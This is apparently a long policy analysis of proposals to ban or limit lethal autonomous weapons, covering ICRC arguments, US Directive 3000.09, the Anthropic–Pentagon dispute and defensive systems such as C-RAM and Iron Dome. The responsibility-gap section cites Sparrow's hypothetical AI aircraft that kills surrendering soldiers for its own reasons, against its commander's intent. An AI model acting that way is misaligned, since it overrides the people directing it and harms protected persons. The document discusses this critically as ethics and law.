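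Civilians present a similar problem, because their protection can depend on their intentions. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he does it to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and soldiers may attack him while he does so. He remains protected if he does it for personal gain, although a camera would record the same behaviour.

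The ICRC concludes that it is difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations. It adds that using them at scale could amount to denying quarter, or fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. An example would be a swarm that keeps attacking soldiers who have already fallen.

But many lawful weapons also cannot detect surrender. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. Nobody expects an artillery crew ten kilometres away to notice raised hands. A supporter of anti-personnel autonomous weapons could ask why these weapons should meet a higher standard.

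The ICRC's account of how the weapons work suggests an answer. Someone chooses where and when an artillery crew fires, using information about who is there, while an autonomous weapon keeps selecting new people to attack for as long as it is active. It may also replace someone who would have noticed a surrender, as when a sentry gun takes over from a guard fifty metres from a fence. This answer is convincing for weapons at close range but weaker for a drone that searches for soldiers far behind the front, where the alternative might be an artillery barrage.

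The legal case for the ban also depends on what machines can do. The ICRC doubts that anyone can reduce the relevant context to a target profile, but if software could recognise surrender as well as a human guard does, much of that case would no longer hold. Supporters of the ban therefore also need an argument that does not depend on how well the machine performs, and they use the dignity argument for this.

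### Why the type of object matters

The ICRC's August paper uses the example of a civilian bus to explain the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature. If an army borrows the bus to move soldiers, the bus may be a lawful target during that time. It looks the same to a sensor after the army returns it to civilian use, so a weapon activated while soldiers were on board may strike it when only civilians are on board.

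The same problem arises with a hotel that houses troops for a week, or a bridge that an enemy column is about to cross. A commander has to keep checking whether attacking either one would still bring a military advantage. If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, Additional Protocol I requires commanders to presume that it is civilian.

A tank or warship remains military no matter who last used it, and it is also easier to recognise. According to the December paper, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon programmed with the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine. A weapon programmed to attack the utility trucks that enemy soldiers drive could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

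The restriction has a military disadvantage. An army could protect its ammunition from autonomous attack by moving it in ordinary lorries, which gives it a reason to use more of them. The other side could still attack the lorries with a weapon whose operator picks each target, but it could not use autonomous weapons against them. This would matter most when jamming cuts the operator's link to the weapon.

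### Police forces and armed groups

The ICRC warns that if companies build anti-personnel autonomous weapons, police and security forces may also use them outside war. Human rights law permits police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A gun that fires at anything warm and moving cannot determine whether a warning would have been enough. The ICRC also expects armed groups and criminals to acquire or modify the weapons, although it cites only general experience with other weapons.

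A software upgrade or a change of doctrine would be enough to remove the human operator from some sentry guns. In 2021 the ICRC reported that remote-controlled sentry guns at some borders and bases already selected human targets by themselves, though to its knowledge an operator still had to authorise each shot. Developers had offered versions that did not need this approval.

This makes an early ban more urgent but also harder to enforce, since an armed group could convert a remote-controlled gun that remained lawful into an autonomous one. Human Rights Watch expects a ban to create a stigma that influences even armed groups and states outside the treaty. A ban would more directly affect manufacturers and police forces in the countries that join.

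Landmines are the closest precedent. CCW parties restricted them in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, requiring fencing and monitoring and limiting how long some mines could stay active. Most states decided this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, while anti-vehicle mines remained lawful. The ICRC reports a vast decrease in mine victims since then but says the reluctance of military powers has prevented complete elimination.

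It therefore prefers the example of blinding lasers, which states banned before anyone had used them in battle. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that blinding lasers are a narrower class of weapon. Armies could give them up without losing much and keep lasers for other purposes, whereas many armies would see military value in a drone that finds enemy soldiers by itself.

The chance for an early ban may not last. According to experts Larson cites, nobody had confirmed any use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly as of August 2026. The ICRC says the same of current practice, except for anti-personnel mines.

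### The dignity argument

The ICRC's 2021 paper and Human Rights Watch both argue that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Killing a person is compatible with respect for their dignity only if someone deliberates about it as a moral agent, who can recognise the value of a life and decide to spare it.
2. An anti-personnel autonomous weapon attacks because sensor data match a profile. Its software cannot deliberate morally, and its user did not choose the victim.
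3. Therefore nobody deliberates in the required way, and the killing violates the victim's dignity.

The ICRC emphasises that a soldier who may lawfully shoot an enemy sometimes decides not to, a choice that a machine applying a profile cannot make. Human Rights Watch adds that a machine cannot comprehend the value of human life. It also warns that profiles could single people out by age, gender or race, either by design or because of bias in the software.

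Shelling seems to respect dignity no better than autonomous weapons do. An artillery crew that fires on a wood full of soldiers does not know who is there or deliberate about any of them. If respect for dignity requires thinking about each victim, most artillery fire and bombing violates it. If a commander need only think carefully about the attack as a whole, one who does so before activating a sentry gun seems to meet the requirement too.

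Supporters of the ban can reply in two ways. They can say that the artillery commander at least decides to attack particular people at a particular place and time, even without knowing their names, and can call off the barrage on learning that they have surrendered, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon decides only that anyone who matches a description will be attacked. Or they can accept that shelling often violates dignity too, but argue that this is no reason to permit another way of violating it.

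The first reply identifies a real difference, but it is one of degree. Soldiers who plan a barrage the day before and fire it at an unobserved road deliberate little about the people on it. A guard who watches a fence through a camera and can stop the gun may deliberate more. The second reply is consistent, but governments that intend to keep their artillery are unlikely to accept it.

The dignity argument also does not explain why the ban should stop at weapons that target people directly. An autonomous munition that destroys a tank kills the crew, and nobody deliberated about their deaths either. The ICRC says its ethical concerns apply to all autonomous weapons that endanger people and are "most acute" for those that target them. It also notes that people who object to algorithms deciding who lives or dies often do not specify which of these weapons they would ban. Dignity gives some reason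 to treat anti-personnel weapons as worse, but the case for drawing the legal line there rests more on concerns about people who are surrendering or wounded.

### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, introduced the argument that nobody may be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Sparrow, a philosopher, imagines an aircraft under the control of sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a person had done this, a court could try them for a war crime. The argument runs:

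1. A war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The designers are not responsible, because they built a system that learns and makes choices they cannot predict.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the system chose its target in a way that the order did not determine.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
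5. Therefore using such weapons in war is unethical.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He writes that soldiers treat people "like vermin" when they kill them and nobody answers for it, and that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. His practical reason is that courts cannot prosecute war crimes without identifiable perpetrators. He allows for accidents and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

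The most disputed premise concerns the commander. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare autonomous weapons with child soldiers. A child may be too immature to bear full responsibility for a killing, but this does not excuse the adults who armed him and sent him to fight, knowing what was likely to happen. Simpson and Müller argue that senior officers and politicians who deploy a weapon with imperfect judgement are similarly responsible for its unjust killings. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also assigns responsibility through the military chain of command. An armed force could also require a senior officer to accept responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does.

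Defenders of the gap argument can reply that a person can be answerable without being guilty. Human Rights Watch argues that holding a person liable for a system beyond human control would be "legally difficult and possibly unjust". International criminal law holds commanders liable for subordinates under their effective control, but a weapon is not a subordinate. A commander who used an approved weapon according to its manual may have had no reason to expect a crime.

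Simpson and Müller concede part of this. They compare an autonomous weapon to a bridge that was built to a proper standard but collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years. People may die although nobody did anything wrong. Autonomous weapons can create a similar "blameworthiness gap", in which someone is responsible for a death but nobody deserves blame for it. They do not think this gap justifies a ban. They conclude that governments must regulate how reliable the weapons have to be, and that some weapons could impose risks fairly enough to be permissible.

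Sparrow's argument does not apply to most existing weapons. He says that weapons which only pursue a target after launch raise no new ethical questions, and his example requires a machine with something like reasons of its own. If a ship's gun hits an airliner because its crew left it in automatic mode near a busy air route, the crew and their commanders can be held responsible. Sparrow says that anti-personnel mines fail his condition because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies, and one could extend this to a simple sentry gun. But the person who laid the mine or switched on the gun seems responsible for accepting the risk that it would kill the wrong person.

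The ICRC maintains that a human always makes the decision to launch an attack and remains accountable for it, so its case does not depend on a responsibility gap either. It is concerned about evidence, because it is hard to hold anyone to account if nobody can explain why an opaque weapon struck a particular person. The responsibility gap is therefore a better argument for banning unpredictable weapons than for banning anti-personnel ones. An anti-personnel sentry gun with a simple rule, for example, could leave a clear record of who activated it and why it fired.

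### What the position permits

The two-tier position permits much autonomous warfare. A ship's gun may shoot down missiles by itself, a tank may automatically stop incoming rockets, and a loitering munition may search for radars in an area without civilians. A force may also use autonomous weapons to destroy crewed tanks and warships, killing the people inside. These permissions apply equally to an invading army and the army it attacks.

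The position also does not cover last-mile drones, which fall outside the ICRC's definition because a person chooses their target. They are excluded even though, if jamming cuts the link and the targeted soldier then raises his hands in the final seconds, the drone is no better than a sentry gun at recognising this.

The requirement that civilians be absent would probably constrain armed forces more than either ban. It would rule out autonomous attacks in towns, including on tanks parked in residential streets. The drone strike on Zaporizhzhia would have broken this requirement. If the drone did aim at propane tanks, the strike would also have broken the restriction to military objectives by nature. It is less clear how the requirement would apply to an automatic battery that protects a city, because the incoming missile is a military objective by nature but the battery intercepts it above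 people's homes.

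## The case that existing law and national policy are enough

Governments that oppose a treaty argue that international humanitarian law already forbids the attacks the ICRC fears, and that each state can use its own procedures to keep its weapons within that law. Some add that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. Directive 3000.09, a detailed United States rule, is an example of such procedures. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it.

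### Where the five governments differ

Russia opposes new rules most bluntly. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 preparatory meeting, its delegate saw no convincing argument for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with the law, but wants each state to decide on its forms and methods. Under that approach, one state could require an officer to approve every strike, while another could treat the decision to launch as enough control.

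The United States wants to explain the existing law in more detail. Its delegate praised the September elements for describing how control and human judgement support compliance with IHL. The delegate asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups on legal and technical issues and more sessions, to work out how the existing rules apply and what measures states should take. States would also voluntarily exchange information on their practice. This request fits the American proposal for five years of work on non-binding guidelines.

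Israel also opposes binding rules, according to WGCU's story. In earlier years its delegates in Geneva argued that autonomous weapons might hit targets more precisely and so reduce harm to civilians and soldiers.

India is more open to further rules and did not claim that existing law was complete. It called the elements a "strong and carefully balanced foundation" and said that the response to these weapons should keep pace with the technology. But it wanted more time for deliberation, warned against stigmatising new technologies or impeding legitimate research, and said that states "inhabit different security realities".

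Türkiye denied that the words "control and human judgment" create a new standard. It also told the expert group that accepting the text did not mean accepting it as settled customary law, the unwritten law that binds states regardless of treaties. Türkiye called the text a "technical reference", according to the United Nations transcript. It also rejected any reading that would require states to share source code.

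In a dispute over a particular strike, a critic could at least ask Russia what form of human control it used, because Russia has said that such control helps to ensure compliance. A critic of Türkiye would have to show that the strike broke some other rule of IHL.

### Does existing law settle who must judge, and when?

The argument that existing law is enough works well for the worst cases. A commander who sends a weapon into a crowded market to attack anything that gives off heat breaks the ban on indiscriminate attacks, so no new treaty is needed to make this illegal. The chair of the talks says in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that some states still want new rules to close gaps in accountability.

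The law is less clear about timing. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This wording implies that people make these decisions, but it does not specify how long before the strike they can make them. The article also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

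Suppose a crew launches a munition to search for radars for forty minutes, and in the thirtieth minute a bus full of civilians stops beside one. If the crew sees the bus on a video link, it must call off the attack. Without a link, the crew would not know the bus was there. One lawyer could conclude that the crew met its legal duty by checking the area before launch, while another could say it should not have used a weapon that left it unable to notice the bus. Under the text of existing law, it is not clear which lawyer is right. The ICRC's proposals would resolve this by requiring that civilians be absent and that a person be able to intervene where feasible.

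The five governments are also not all bound by the same law. Russia is a party to Additional Protocol I, but the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not. Customary law still requires those four to distinguish civilians from military targets and to respect proportionality, but lawyers disagree about whether it also requires states to review new weapons. The American military conducts such reviews under its own policy. The claim that existing law is enough therefore depends partly on national policy, which a government can change on its own.

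The United States itself told the September meeting that the experts needed more time on how existing rules apply and on when a modified weapon needs another review. A government can consistently say that the law is adequate and only needs explaining, but if two states explain it differently, voluntary guidelines give neither a reason to change its position. Existing law makes clear that commanders and states remain responsible, but it does not specify how close to the strike a person must make a judgment.

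### Vague terms and rivals who ignore a ban

American delegations have long objected to the phrase "meaningful human control". They argue that people can exercise judgement over a weapon without controlling each of its actions by hand, and that manual control does not guarantee good judgement. A pilot who fires at a dot on a screen is in control but may know little about the target. Officers also cannot train a crew to exercise "meaningful" control unless someone defines what that requires.

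The American alternative to "meaningful human control", "appropriate levels of human judgment", is also vague. IHL too relies on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", which armed forces have learned to apply through manuals, training and cases. Vagueness is a good reason to define the human role before making it binding, but it is a weaker objection to the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons triggered by a person's presence, because that ban does not depend on the word "meaningful".

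Opponents also argue that a ban would restrain only the states that obey it. This is true of existing law as well, so the strength of the objection depends on how much a law-abiding state would lose. It would lose little by giving up a sentry gun that a guard could operate instead, but it could lose much more if jamming grounded its piloted drones while the enemy's autonomous drones kept finding soldiers.

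American military planners take this risk seriously. A revised US doctrine on choosing targets, approved in April 2026, says that fast warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The same concern can lead states to leave a ban they have already joined. Some European countries recently withdrew from the landmine treaty over Russian threats, according to the Straits Times story. The risk would be greater for autonomous weapons, because breaches would be harder to prove.

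This is a good argument against giving up weapons that a country's defence may depend on, but a weaker one against limits that require states to give up little, such as a ban on autonomous guns for policing.

### Could precise machines spare civilians?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the best-known version of the humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons in the 2000s. It runs roughly as follows:

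1. Soldiers kill civilians partly because they are frightened, angry or exhausted, or because they see what they expect to see.
2. A machine has none of these emotions. It also need not fire first to protect itself, so it can wait for better information.
3. Engineers could add software that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and blocks it if it fails. Arkin called this an "ethical governor".
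4. Such machines might therefore obey the law better than soldiers do in some situations, and using them there would save civilians.

Arkin supported the first step with a US Army survey from the Iraq war, in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. He had narrow military tasks in mind, and supported a moratorium until robots could meet a high standard.

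In a working paper submitted to the Geneva group in 2018, the United States argued more broadly that autonomy in weapons already had humanitarian benefits and could bring more. Its examples included munitions that deactivate themselves, software that estimates the effects of an attack, and automated targeting. It also argued that better defences reduce the need to fire back at once. Several of these benefits do not require a weapon that selects its own targets. For example, a commander can use software to estimate the blast and then decide whether to attack.

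"Precision" can mean accuracy, which is hitting the chosen target, or discrimination, which is choosing the right one. The evidence from Ukraine is mainly about accuracy. The analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated in 2025 that software guidance in the last part of a flight could raise a drone's success rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. This may spare bystanders from drones that lose their signal and crash. But the operator has already chosen the target, so the figures do not show that software would choose well.

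Choosing targets is harder when most of the objects in an area are civilian. If software recognised 99 per cent of military lorries and mistook 1 per cent of civilian lorries for military ones, it would pick out about ten of each in an area with ten military lorries and a thousand civilian ones. Around half its attacks would hit civilian lorries, even though it classified 99 per cent of lorries correctly. A person might do better or worse in the same place, and Arkin's argument depends on that comparison.

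Nobody appears to have published such a comparison from a battlefield. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could significantly reduce harm, but gave no figures. By August 2026 there was no confirmed case of the most disputed use, against people. The Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia is a counterexample to the claim of precision, because the drone apparently picked a civilian target and then missed it, but one case is weak evidence of how precise these weapons are on average.

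Fewer civilian deaths per attack also might not mean fewer overall. If autonomous weapons halved the civilian deaths per attack but were so cheap that an army attacked three times as often, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Arkin's argument is still a good reason to test these weapons and to hesitate before banning every use of them, but the field evidence does not yet support the claim that they spare civilians when they choose targets.

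### How Directive 3000.09 works

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Its definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the Geneva definition.

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that searches for enemy artillery and attacks by itself. Under the directive, it would go through these stages:

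1. Engineers may experiment with prototypes without the senior review. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, explained this to Breaking Defense.
2. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries responsible for policy and for research, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the project. They consider, among other things, whether the design allows for human judgement and whether there is a plan for testing it.
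3. Testers check the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to deceive them. The drone must keep its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further input.
4. Before the Army fields the drone, senior officials review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the one for research.
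5. Commanders who use it must follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement.

Some weapons do not need the senior review, including many defensive systems that an operator supervises. For the others, the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review if there is an urgent military need, but lawyers must still review the weapon.

The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, like the first, does not explain what "appropriate levels of human judgment" are. American officials have defended this flexibility because people need to play different roles in using a gun that stops missiles and a drone that hunts vehicles. They understand judgement to cover how, when, where and why a force uses a weapon, so an officer can exercise it before launching the weapon.

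The directive therefore does not ban autonomous weapons, even those that target people. Its procedural requirements are stricter than those in the Geneva elements, because it names the officials who must approve a weapon and specifies what they must check. But a project's sponsors and reviewers belong to the same department, and outsiders cannot easily learn which weapons passed review.

The United States also promoted this approach abroad through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023. The declaration calls for legal reviews, senior oversight of high-risk uses, training, testing, and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than fifty states had endorsed it by late 2024, including Israel and Türkiye but not Russia or India. It is not legally binding, and no international body checks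 whether states follow it. Austria endorsed it too but still wants a treaty, so a state's endorsement does not mean it considers such commitments enough.

### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but by early December the department did not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 text was probably still in force. Congress should learn of any change even if the public does not, because the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days.

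People in Washington wanted different things from the update. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid revision could compress testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. CSIS, a Washington research institute, wanted the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The rule would then cover some systems in which the drone itself makes few decisions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposed tighter definitions instead of a full rewrite.

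Other decisions in 2026 already favoured speed. The April targeting doctrine describes a future move from systems in which people initiate actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas". When reporters asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human was "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI did not select or strike targets autonomously. The two accounts are consistent if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine a possible future. But the department could change that practice without breaking its own directive, which does not require a human in the loop.

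ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September Hegseth told officials to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Ten days may be enough to review a net gun similar to one the lawyers already know, but it is a short time to examine a vision system based on machine learning, particularly if the lawyers need engineers to explain its test results.

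The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring its scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate available authorities if Congress does not pass legislation.

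The requirement for human judgement remains in place. But a single administration can rewrite national policy, shorten the reviews and grant waivers, which weakens the claim that such policy can replace a treaty. A treaty would be harder to change, although a state could still withdraw from it.

### What Congress has required

Congress has mostly asked for information about autonomous weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* covers notifying Congress of waivers under the directive. Notification allows members to object to a waiver but does not give them a veto.

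The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in the bill for fiscal year 2027, which it approved on 10 June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would put into law a framework for autonomous weapons that emphasises human judgement and ultimate human responsibility. In the same bill, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. If the bill became law, a future defense secretary could not remove the framework by rewriting a directive.

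The bill would also authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and authority over operational testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* noted in the autumn that only the Senate committee's version contained this provision and that it might be left out of the final act. Letting the command that uses the weapons help oversee their testing could speed up improvements, but it would also give the testers a stake in the result.

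### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether a supplier may set stricter limits than the law does. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, but in September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

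Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a television interview on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). These restrictions are broader than those in the final offer in the petition, but he may have been referring to different terms.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most capable AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he accepted that the military must make operational decisions and said the two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas". The Pentagon could answer that it has its own tests to catch unreliable weapons, and that commanders cannot depend on software whose supplier decides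 which lawful missions it will support. Anthropic could reply that the directive allows waivers and that a supplier may never see the test results.

On 4 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which barred contractors from using its products in their work for the department. The company challenged each designation in a different court:

| Court | Law | Ruling | Main reasoning |
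|---|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in California, August 2026 | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Struck down the designation | The department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism |
| Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, September 2026 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Upheld the designation, 2–1 | The department reasonably feared that Anthropic's restrictions could stop Claude from performing national-security tasks |

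The majority of the appeals court saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By then the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

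Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. If the majority is right, a company that openly limits what its software does in weapons may risk exclusion from defence work.

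Other laboratories accepted terms closer to the Pentagon's. In late February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement that, by the company's account, allowed use for all lawful purposes. The agreement barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work. OpenAI's clause sounds similar to Anthropic's restriction, but it applies only where existing rules require human control, and no American rule requires it for every autonomous weapon.

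The dispute was still open in late November. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon planned to move all its classified work off Claude by that month. Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic won, the result would settle only how the government may treat a supplier, since neither lawsuit depends on whether the military may lawfully use AI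 models in fully autonomous weapons.

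## The case for allowing autonomous weapons only in defensive roles

Some people who want strict limits on autonomous weapons would still let a ship shoot down missiles by itself. They would allow a weapon to select and attack targets without an operator only to stop an incoming attack. Because this rule depends on the weapon's task rather than on a state's right of self-defence, it applies equally to an invader and the state it invades. Armed forces would have to give up little that they already rely on, so the rule is easier to get agreement on than most.

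### The 2015 letter and the defensive exception

On 28 July 2015, at an artificial intelligence conference in Buenos Aires, researchers issued an open letter calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, both professors of AI, presented it to the press. Tegmark (2015) counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories in *Open letter on AI weapons*. The Future of Life Institute (2015), the non-profit that helped to organise the letter, later reported 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 researchers in those fields.

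The letter did not define "offensive". Read literally, it would ban only weapons that are both offensive and beyond meaningful human control. It would allow an unsupervised anti-missile gun, because the gun is defensive, and a tank-hunting drone, if people kept enough control over it. A rule that allows autonomous weapons only in defensive roles is stricter, since it forbids the drone however closely people supervise it.

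The most precise wording of a defensive exception comes from the US Department of Defense and predates the letter. In 2012 the department allowed weapons under human supervision to select and attack targets other than people for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack arrives too fast for people to handle, and a saturation attack brings too many weapons at once.

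Legal scholars have since suggested an international version. Under it, a person would normally choose every target, though states could agree on exceptions. A supervised weapon could fire by itself only if it were limited to defending against objects.

Ajey Lele, a retired Indian air force officer, predicted that the nature of warfare would itself make fully autonomous weapons defensive, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). But Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy, which seeks out and attacks radars, was arguably an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s.

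### Why stopping a missile is different

The case for a defensive exception rests on the weapon's targets and the consequences of delay. A missile has nobody aboard, cannot surrender, and remains a military target throughout its flight. Almost nothing else flies straight at a warship at twice the speed of sound, so even a crude target profile can identify such a missile. The crew also knows the water or ground around the weapon far better than it would know a search area behind enemy lines.

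Waiting is more dangerous in defence than in attack. An attacking commander who is unsure whether a lorry is military can usually leave it alone and look again later. If a ship's crew fails to fire at an incoming missile, the ship may sink and sailors may die, while firing at a flock of birds by mistake only wastes ammunition. This imbalance between the two mistakes is the best reason to treat defence separately, but it disappears if the object on the radar might be an airliner.

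### How many seconds a person has

Suppose a missile flies at 700 metres a second and a ship's radar detects it at 10 kilometres. It will arrive in 10,000 ÷ 700, or about 14.3 seconds. The other numbers in this calculation are illustrative assumptions, as real ones vary with the gun and the weather:

1. The radar and computer take 4 seconds to establish a track and compare it with the target profile. The missile is now 7.2 kilometres away.
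2. The first rounds should meet the missile 2 kilometres from the ship. If they meet it much later, the gun has no time for another burst, and debris may hit the ship anyway. The missile reaches that point 11.4 seconds after detection.
3. Rounds that average 1,000 metres a second need 2 seconds to get there, so the gun must open fire at 9.4 seconds.
4. A person therefore has 9.4 − 4 = 5.4 seconds.

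In general, the time for a human decision is (D − d)/v − d/u − t, where D is the detection distance, d the distance at which the rounds should meet the missile, v the missile's speed, u the rounds' average speed and t the tracking time.

In 5.4 seconds, a sailor already watching the screen can stop the gun if he knows the ship's own helicopter is returning on that bearing, but he doesn't have time to radio an unidentified aircraft and wait for an answer. If four missiles arrive together, he has just over a second for each.

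Against the fastest threats, navies want a ship's defensive gun to fire unless its operator vetoes it. If the gun had to wait for approval, six seconds of distraction could lose the ship. With a veto, an operator distracted for that long would only miss a chance to catch a mistake.

The answer depends heavily on the threat. The table's speeds are rounded, and the other assumptions above still apply to the slower missile.

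| Threat | Speed and distance | Time to arrival | Room for a human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic missile | 700 m/s, 10 km | 14 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Subsonic missile | 300 m/s, 10 km | 33 seconds | About 21 seconds |
| Rocket-propelled grenade fired at a tank | 300 m/s, 100 m | A third of a second | None |
| Propeller-driven attack drone | 50 m/s, 10 km | 200 seconds | A minute or more |
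| Person running towards a fence | 5 m/s, 200 m | 40 seconds | Enough to look and shout a warning |

Nobody can approve a shot at the grenade in time, but an operator has time to approve one at the slow drone. If an interceptor flies at 80 metres a second, its operator can spend a minute identifying the drone and the interceptor will still reach it more than 4 kilometres from the base.

For slow drones, the argument for autonomy therefore depends more on the number of drones than on their speed. If sixty drones arrive together and a single operator needs ten seconds to check each one, the checks will take 600 seconds, but the base has only 200. Three or more operators could share the work, though this may be expensive and jamming may cut their links. Still, a shortage of staff is a weaker reason to remove human approval than the speed of a grenade that arrives in a third of a second.

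Participants at the 2016 meeting asked whether defensive systems work too fast for people to intervene. According to the ICRC, a speaker replied that the American gun under discussion operated only for limited periods. Operating the gun for shorter periods leaves fewer occasions for something to go wrong, but it doesn't give the operator more time to intervene when something does.

### Guns, interceptors and their crews

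The ICRC reported that at least 30 states had missile- and rocket-defence weapons by 2016, and that some had been in use since the 1980s. The American Phalanx, for example, is a 20-millimetre ship's gun with its own radar. The US military adapted it for land as the Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system (C-RAM) after troops in Iraq asked in 2004 for protection from rockets and mortars.

C-RAM's computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of airliners and friendly aircraft, and uses them to calculate zones in which the gun may fire. The gun's rounds self-destruct if they miss, so that they do not fall on people nearby. A commander decides when to activate the gun and can switch it off at any time. Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told the meeting that the system had shot down projectiles in hundreds of attacks since 2005, and participants heard of no reported collateral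 damage in 11 years. This record is encouraging, although it comes from the weapon's owner.

Iron Dome, an Israeli system, defends a larger area with interceptor missiles. Its radar tracks a rocket, its computer calculates the trajectory, and the battery engages only rockets classed as high-priority threats under its settings. People therefore make some of the important decisions before an attack, when they choose those settings. Operators then supervise the battery. Lele put Iron Dome's success rate at about 90 per cent, but participants at the meeting also heard that the system had misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats.

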